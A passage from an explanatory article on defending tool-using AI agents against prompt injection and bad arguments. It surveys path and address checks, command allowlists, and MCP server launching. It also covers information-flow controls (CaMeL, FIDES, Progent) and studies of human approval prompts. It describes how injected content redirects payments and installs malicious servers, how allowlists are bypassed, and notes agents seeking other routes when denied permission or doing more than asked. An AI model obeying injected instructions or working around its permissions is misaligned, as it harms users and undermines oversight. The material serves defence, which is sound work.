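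The Open Group's *Coverage for src/agent/tools/git.py*, a test report with the source code of an agent's git tools, contains a sound version of the check. The code joins the requested name to the permitted folder, then follows every link and parent reference to resolve the result to its real location. It then tests whether that location is inside the permitted folder, comparing whole folder names instead of characters. If it is, the function returns the resolved path, so the next step uses the same path the code checked.

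#### Web addresses

Markdownify's first repair failed because it checked only the text of the address. A better check follows the request:

1. Accept only ordinary web addresses.
2. Look up the host name and reject the request if any of the resulting IP addresses is private or belongs to the server's own machine.
3. Connect to an IP address that passed. If the software looks up the name a second time, the answer may have changed.
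4. Turn off automatic redirects, and repeat the whole check for each new address.

This protects internal services. It doesn't stop an agent from sending private data to a public address that an attacker owns.

#### Database queries

In a parameterised query, the developer writes the SQL with a placeholder, and the program sends the value separately. AgentReady's *MCP security best practices*, a vendor's guide, gives the example of a query that finds documents from a certain domain. The placeholder `$1` appears where the domain belongs, so the database treats the value as a domain name even if it contains SQL.

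Placeholders work for values but not for table or column names. If the model has to choose a column, the server should check its choice against a fixed list.

#### Identifiers that are hard to get wrong

A developer can also choose identifiers so that a miscopied one is unlikely to match anything. If a shop numbers its baskets 1001, 1002 and so on, a model that miscopies one digit may open another customer's basket. The Model Context Protocol recommends that servers without a login use long random identifiers with a limited lifetime. An identifier of this kind with a wrong digit almost certainly matches no basket, so the server returns an error. The error should explain that the basket is unknown or has expired, so that the model can create a new one.

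International bank account numbers use check digits for a similar purpose. The bank's software calculates them from the rest of the number and can detect any single wrong character. But it can't detect that an attacker has substituted their own account number, because that number has valid check digits too.

### Why lists of commands and patterns fail

Some agents can run many different programs, so a developer can't write a check for every parameter. A common alternative is a list of commands that the agent may run without approval, often with a second list of forbidden patterns.

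Lists of safe commands usually name programs, but much of the risk lies in the options. A file-search program, for example, may have an option that runs another program on every file it finds. Trail of Bits got three popular agents to run code of its choice by adding options to commands that the agents could run without approval. It considers such lists fundamentally flawed unless the agent also runs in a sandbox, which limits what any command can reach.

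OX Security, another security company, found the same weakness in Upsonic and Flowise, two applications for building agents. According to its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, both allowed only certain programs, such as `python` and `npx`, but some of those programs had options that could run any command. Upsonic responded by adding a warning for users.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant whose filter compared commands with fixed text in a permitted list and a forbidden list. When a command matched the permitted list, the filter skipped the forbidden list, so an attacker could add a forbidden command to a permitted one. Some permitted programs could also start other programs.

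Adding more forbidden patterns provides limited protection because command-line programs have hundreds of options between them, and new versions add more. A filter that blocked only `--output` in git would miss shortened forms of the option and every other option that can write a file.

The hyphen check in `git_diff` also forbids a pattern, but it works because it covers a whole class of values. The `target` parameter never needs to contain an option, so the server can reject every option without knowing what each one does. A general command tool can't use this rule because its users need some options.

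### Putting the warning in the tool's description

Repairing a server requires access to its code. For cases where that is impractical, Shi and colleagues propose SpellSmith, a system that uses the model itself as the check. It works in three steps:

1. A risk analysis reads the tool's name, description and schema. It identifies sensitive operations, such as opening files, and the parameters that could bring in an attacker's value.
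2. SpellSmith rewrites the description. The new text names the risks and the parameters involved, and tells the model which requests to refuse and what to check before a call.
3. When the model is about to call the tool, SpellSmith asks it to reconsider the user's intention, the tool and the arguments. The model can then change the call or abandon it.

The researchers tested it with 792 malicious prompts aimed at 130 tools on 45 servers. The prompts used ten known methods for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one attempt succeeded:

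| Text added to the tool's description | Without reconsidering the call | With reconsidering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| A general warning | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| A warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 9.09% | 0.13% |

The 0.13 percent figure is one prompt out of 792 and depends on both parts of the system. Reconsidering the call has the larger effect, reducing the rate from 63.89 to 3.16 percent on its own, while the new descriptions alone reduce it to 9.09 percent. A warning about the wrong flaw also worked much better than a general one, which suggests that detailed instructions to be careful help the model even if the risk analysis is mistaken.

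Shi and colleagues argue that a warning system takes less work than repairing code and applies more widely. In their sample, a repair changed an average of 204 lines in more than three files, and some repaired servers remained exploitable. A warning system can cover command injection, path traversal and forged requests without anyone having to understand each server's code. The 204-line average probably overstates the work needed to fix a simple flaw, since the two checks in `git_diff` take only a few lines.

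The main objection to SpellSmith is that it relies on the model to comply. An attacker who can get the model to write a dangerous argument may also be able to get it to classify the argument as safe. The server, which still has its flaw, will then act on the call. The hyphen check in `git_diff` gives the same result however persuasive the attacker's text is, and it also protects the server when calls don't come from the model.

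The experiment leaves much of this objection unanswered. It used only GPT-4o, an old model, and models differ greatly in how they respond to tool descriptions. Its prompts came from existing methods, so the results don't show how well SpellSmith resists an attacker who writes new prompts to defeat it. All 792 prompts were malicious, so an agent that refused every request would have scored a perfect 0 percent, and the results don't show how many legitimate calls the system would block.

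SpellSmith also assumes that the tool server is honest. A model that follows warnings in tool descriptions may also follow instructions in a poisoned description. The method is therefore most useful as temporary protection for an honest server whose flaws nobody has fixed yet.

### The dispute over MCP's local servers

OX Security and Anthropic disagree about who has to check the command that starts a tool server. A host starts a local server by running a command from a configuration file, then exchanges messages with it over the STDIO channel. An agent that can edit the file may be able to change the command, even though the command isn't an argument of a tool call.

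In 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* claimed that this way of launching servers is unsafe by design. The official software kits run any command they receive, even one that doesn't start a working server, as SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* explains. This is harmless if the user wrote the command, but OX found applications that let visitors enter one through a web page, sometimes without logging in. It also found that hidden instructions in web content could make Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent, add a malicious server to its configuration without any action by the user. Other editors asked for at least one approval.

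OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and reported more than ten flaws rated High or Critical. It also estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable and cites over 150 million downloads. Those larger numbers are weaker evidence because a program that uses the official kit is exposed only if an outsider can influence its configuration.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes the company's reply that the design is "a secure default". According to OX, Anthropic considers developers responsible for checking the input. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, took the same position about its own MCP connector. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's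 only apparent response was to update its guidance, which now advises developers to use such connections with caution.

OX wants the official kits to start only servers declared in advance in a manifest, or to accept only commands on a list. According to SecurityWeek, it also proposes running the commands in a sandbox and making developers turn on a "dangerous mode" before they can use unchecked commands.

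Anthropic has a reasonable point about the mechanism. Starting a local program means running a command, and the kit can't determine whether that command came from the developer or from a stranger on a web page. The application can, so it is the best place for the check. OX's own work also shows the weakness of one of its remedies, a list of permitted commands, because Upsonic and Flowise already had such lists. A manifest that fixes the whole command, including its options, would avoid that problem.

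But OX is right that leaving the check to developers has worked badly. Many separate projects made the same mistake, and a kit that refused unlisted commands by default would have prevented much of the damage. GitHub's installation was an exception in OX's tests, so effective checks are possible. OX sells products that detect this pattern, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, but the successful attacks on live platforms don't depend on its estimates. Anthropic is also no longer the only steward of MCP, since it donated the protocol to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025.

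The rules are clearer for tool calls, because the Model Context Protocol makes the server responsible for validating every input. A server may also publish a schema for a tool's results. If it does, the results must follow the schema, and hosts should check that they do. This check can catch a damaged identifier before the model copies it into the next call, but only 234 of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues surveyed had such a schema. These rules don't cover the command that starts a server, so they don't settle the dispute.

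### Which check stops which example

The table applies the checks on form and meaning to examples from earlier sections. "No" means that the harmful or mistaken value gets through.

| Example | Does a schema or constrained decoding stop it? | Does a check by the server stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "five" as `max_count` | Yes | Yes, if the server checks types |
| A call to `git_compare`, which doesn't exist | Yes, if decoding allows only the listed tools | Yes |
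| `v2.0` as the last release, which nobody named | No | Only if no such version exists |
| An option as the `target` of `git_diff` | Only with a suitable pattern | Yes, the hyphen check |
| The payroll folder as `repo_path` | No | Yes, if the server is limited to Ana's project and resolves the path first |
| `/home/ana/R&D` in a shell command | No | Yes, if the server passes the path separately, without a shell |
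| The address of an internal wage system | No | Yes, if the server checks the IP address and every redirect |
| SQL inside a value | Only with a suitable pattern | Yes, a parameterised query |
| `production` when Ana wanted `staging` | No | No, both branches exist |
| An invented package name that an attacker has registered | No | No, the package exists |
| The attacker's account number in Ana's payment | No | No, the account exists |
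| A malicious tool's extra parameter | No, and strict mode may force the model to fill it in | No, the attacker runs the server |

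## Controlling where arguments come from and what tools can reach

No check on form or meaning stops the payment to the attacker's account. That account number differs in origin from the ones in Ana's list of saved payees, because it came from an invoice that a stranger could edit, while Ana supplied the others herself.

A host that tracks where data comes from can act on this difference without judging whether a number looks suspicious. Researchers call this information-flow control. As the agent works, the host labels each piece of data with its source, copies the label to everything derived from that data, and checks the labels before a consequential call.

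### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025, and many later studies use it for comparison. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it divides the work between two language models. The privileged model plans the task but never receives the material the agent reads. The quarantined model reads that material but can't call tools. For Ana's invoice, the plan might be:

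```python
invoice = read_file("INV-207.pdf")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account, amount and reference", invoice)
send_payment(bill.account, bill.amount, bill.reference)
```

The payment then goes through four steps:

1. The privileged model receives Ana's request, without the invoice, and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the first line and labels the contents of the file as untrusted.
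3. The quarantined model extracts the three values and returns them in a fixed format. The interpreter gives each value the invoice's label.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call.

The fixed plan already stops one attack. An instruction in the invoice to make a second payment has no effect, because the plan contains only one `send_payment` call and the model that reads the instruction can't add another.

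But the plan doesn't protect the account number. The planted instruction can make the quarantined model return 58820146, or the attacker can replace the printed number. The agent then makes the sequence of calls Ana wanted, but the money goes to the attacker. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, and he credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw. CaMeL's labels and policy are meant to fix it.

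*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a CaMeL label records where a value came from and who may read it. In the paper's extension of CaMeL, a value derived from several others takes the label of the least trusted one, so an attacker can't make an account number look trustworthy by having the agent reformat it or combine it with Ana's data.

### A payment policy and a request it wrongly blocks

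Ana's company might write this policy:

```
when the agent calls send_payment(account, amount, reference):
    if account came from Ana's request or her saved payees:
        if amount is at most 2000: allow
        otherwise: ask Ana
    otherwise: block
```

If the designer is a saved payee, the plan has to get the account number from the payee list instead of the invoice. The policy blocks a payment to the attacker's number and asks Ana about a payment of 12,000. It doesn't check where the amount came from, so an attacker who changed 1,200 to 1,900 would make her overpay. The agent also must not be able to edit the payee list, or an injected instruction could add the attacker to it first.

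Suppose Ana hires a photographer for the first time and asks the agent to pay the invoice. The invoice is genuine, but the account number appears nowhere else, so the policy blocks a payment that Ana wants and is entitled to make. The company could ask her to confirm the account number instead, but she may not know it.

A stricter policy would block more legitimate requests. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This rule would prevent the overpayment, but it would also block every invoice payment unless Ana typed the amount herself.

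A trusted origin is not always enough. If the agent should pay the designer but picks the printer's account from the saved payees, the policy still allows the payment. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) addresses arguments that come from a trusted source but that the user never authorised. *SPILLWAY* (2026) takes permitted destinations from the user's task and from structured results of read-only tools. It proposes this as a fixed check on destinations, to be used alongside a separate defence that checks meaning.

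### How FIDES hides untrusted data from the model

CaMeL's privileged model must plan without reading the data, which is awkward when the next step depends on a document's contents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses a call after each result. When a result contains untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool without reading the contents.

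If the model opens the variable, FIDES treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential calls. The agent can avoid this by having a quarantined model read an email and answer only yes or no when asked whether the sender wants a meeting. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

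FIDES can also apply different rules to different arguments of the same call. A policy for sending a message might require a trusted recipient but allow text from a web page. A second label records who may read each value. If Ana's agent compared versions of the payroll files, FIDES could use this label to prevent it from emailing the result to her designer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies off. With the policies on, they never succeeded. However, the researchers labelled as untrusted every data field that AgentDojo's attacks target. The result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but a company wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would target.

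The policies had a large cost even when nobody was attacking. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed, and the last row is the plain average of the other four:

| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Team chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
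| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 8 percent compares FIDES with a basic agent under policy enforcement. FIDES scored 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent. Part of that gap came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables, and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41 to 68 percent. But like the photographer's invoice, many of the blocked banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which even a better model can't do without breaking the policy.

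FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it isn't designed to stop tool poisoning.

### Progent's rules for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts arguments without tracking their origin. It checks every call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. The rules use JSON Schema, like a tool's own schema, but apply only to the current task. In the paper's example, an agent summarising recent emails for its user may read 20 emails and send Slack messages only to `alice`.

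In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, compares the old and new rules. Progent applies the new rules automatically unless they allow a call that the old ones didn't, in which case someone has to approve them. Only 6 percent of the changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

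On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without a notable loss of completed tasks, even though the test setup approved every expansion. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

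Ana's payment request contains no account number, so Progent's first rule has to allow any account. Once the agent has read the invoice, the language model may narrow the rule to the account number printed on it, and the solver would accept the change because it only removes permissions. If an attacker has altered the invoice, Progent would allow payments to the attacker and block payments to the designer. Shi, He and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs.

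### What later tests found

Two papers from 2026, *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), reran CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo:

| System | Test | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | *Kairos* | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| Progent | *Kairos* | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| CaMeL | *Kairos* | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| Progent | *SecureClaw* | at least 3.2% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0% | 29.9% |

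The exact losses are uncertain because both papers promote a rival system and *SecureClaw* had to adapt the released code. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) give CaMeL a much higher completion rate of 67 percent, but their reference for it lists a different paper. Still, in both reruns CaMeL blocks nearly every attack and completes far fewer tasks than Progent.

CaMeL's protection depends on its settings. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data, much like the altered account number. These attacks succeeded in 23.1 percent of cases against CaMeL's normal setting and in none against its strict one. The other defences tested each let through between 22.2 and 50.0 percent of them.

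Progent has performed fairly well in independent tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) measured a success rate of 4.2 percent for a standard attack and 2.6 percent for one written to defeat Progent. The second figure comes from only one handmade attack, and a determined attacker would try many. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), Progent with handwritten policies stopped every attack.

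*INFUSE* found no measurable benefit from Progent or a CaMeL-style control on agents that run shell commands. It tested simplified adaptations, so the result may not hold for the full systems. Shell commands are probably harder to control this way because they put the program, its options and its data into one string, which leaves fewer separate arguments to label or restrict.

Other researchers have extended CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before the agent makes any call, so a plan that would break a rule at its last step fails before any of its earlier steps run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to groups of agents, where an injection that one agent reads could reach another.

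### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Any of these checks can fail, so what the agent's account can reach also matters. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. If Ana's agent only compares versions of her project, its account needs only permission to read one repository. A planted request to read the payroll files would then fail even if the model followed it and the tool server lacked the path check that was missing from the old git server.

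This limit has to apply to the account, not just to one tool. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way when denied permission. An agent whose `git_diff` tool can't open the payroll folder may still read the files if it can run shell commands from an account with access. Some participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do.

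Read-only tools prevent an agent from changing data, but they don't prevent leaks like the one in the Markdownify demonstration. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison quotes a stricter rule, that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in. A host could follow this rule by removing the payment tool once the agent opens an outside document, though Ana would then have to pay her invoices herself.

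A correctly configured sandbox can contain an attacker who has taken over a tool server, but Tallam and Miller point out that it doesn't stop the misuse of a permitted function. If the agent is allowed to send email, an attacker can have it email private data. Network limits have the same gap when an approved site lets anyone post messages or upload files.

Reversible actions help with honest mistakes as well as attacks. A tool that moves files to a recycle bin would have let the Antigravity user recover his drive, and a payment tool that waits an hour would give Ana time to cancel. Reversibility doesn't help with a leak, because nobody can take back data that an attacker has copied.

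### Do people notice a wrong argument?

Many hosts rely on the user to catch what the software misses. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each reviewed 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions were unsafe. Each participant used one of four types of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
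| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Exact arguments were of limited help, partly because they often didn't reveal the problem. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent's request to send `report.csv` to the auditor looked fine, but the agent had built the file from the full invoice records. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests could be recognised only from the agent's earlier steps.

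In the remaining third of cases, the evidence was in the call itself, such as a forbidden recipient. These cases test most directly whether people notice a wrong argument. Participants approved 10 of 40 such requests with the full log and 7 of 40 with the organised version, even though the user's restriction was on the screen.

With numbers this small, the study can't establish that the organised version was better than the log. Its participants were probably also more alert than ordinary users, because half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe. At work, nearly every request is harmless, and people learn to click through the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in reviews of code written by AI. As 400 reviewers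 gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent and their requests for changes fell by half. The code may have improved over that time, so habit might not explain the whole change.

Unhelpful approval prompts make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

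#### Approving the exact call

A confirmation is useless if the agent can describe one call and send another. European payment rules address a similar problem by tying a customer's approval code to the amount and payee, so changing either invalidates the code. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, recommend the same for agents. They audited ten software systems that run agents and could test eight for this protection. In four of the eight, the call could change after approval.

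They also tested whether the agent or trusted software should write the approval prompt. In one attack, the user asked for a report to go to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to the attacker. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved when they read the agent's own description, which omitted the copy, and all 15 refused when the software generated the prompt from the actual call. Across all the attacks, the approvers caught 30 percent with the agent's descriptions and 98 percent with the software's prompts. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results may not hold for human approvers, who can tire of checking details such as account numbers.

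Even an accurate prompt may not be enough for Ana's payment. It would show the account number 58820146, but she probably doesn't remember her designer's number. A host that tracks where arguments come from could add that the number came from the invoice and differs from the one saved for the designer, which would give Ana a specific reason to stop.

### Enforce rules or train the model?

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on rules outside the model. Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. This needs no policies and lets the agent handle unanticipated tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore every such instruction. Willison considers even a 99 percent detection rate a failure in security, because attackers will search for the 1 percent that gets through.

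Recent tests support his concern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which change in response to the defence. On a small Qwen model, the highest success rates averaged 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. The defences that worked best against fixed attacks, including Meta SecAlign (a model trained to resist injection), let through up to 50 percent of the adaptive ones.

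*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups for keeping secrets and found that every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But filtering out a secret is easier than enforcing a payment policy, because the developer knows the secret in advance and may not know every account Ana will want to pay.

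The main argument for training is flexibility. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks that change as the agent works. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed about 50 percent of them under attack, and every defence added to it sharply reduced that share. Meta SecAlign completed 53.4 percent, the most of any defended system. However, attacks on it succeeded more than four times as often as they did in the AgentDojo benchmark, where the rate was 1.9 percent.

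Policies also take work to write and maintain, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, admits that he has trouble with such rules. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools will end up with inconsistent and duplicated policies. They sell security services to such organisations, but the problem is plausible because each new tool brings new arguments to consider.

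The guarantees are also limited to what the labels and policies describe. FIDES controls direct data flows, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times. No call contains the number, but the site's owner can learn it by counting the requests.

Enforcement is still the better choice for arguments that can do serious harm and have few legitimate values, such as the recipient of a payment or the folder to delete. An attacker can keep rewording an instruction until a trained model obeys it, but rewording doesn't change where an account number came from. For open-ended work, where nobody can list the acceptable values in advance, a developer has to rely more on training and on limiting what the agent can reach.

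The two approaches also work together. In Shi, He and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 6.8 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8 percent against Meta SecAlign. Adding Progent reduced these rates to 0.5 and 0.3 percent.
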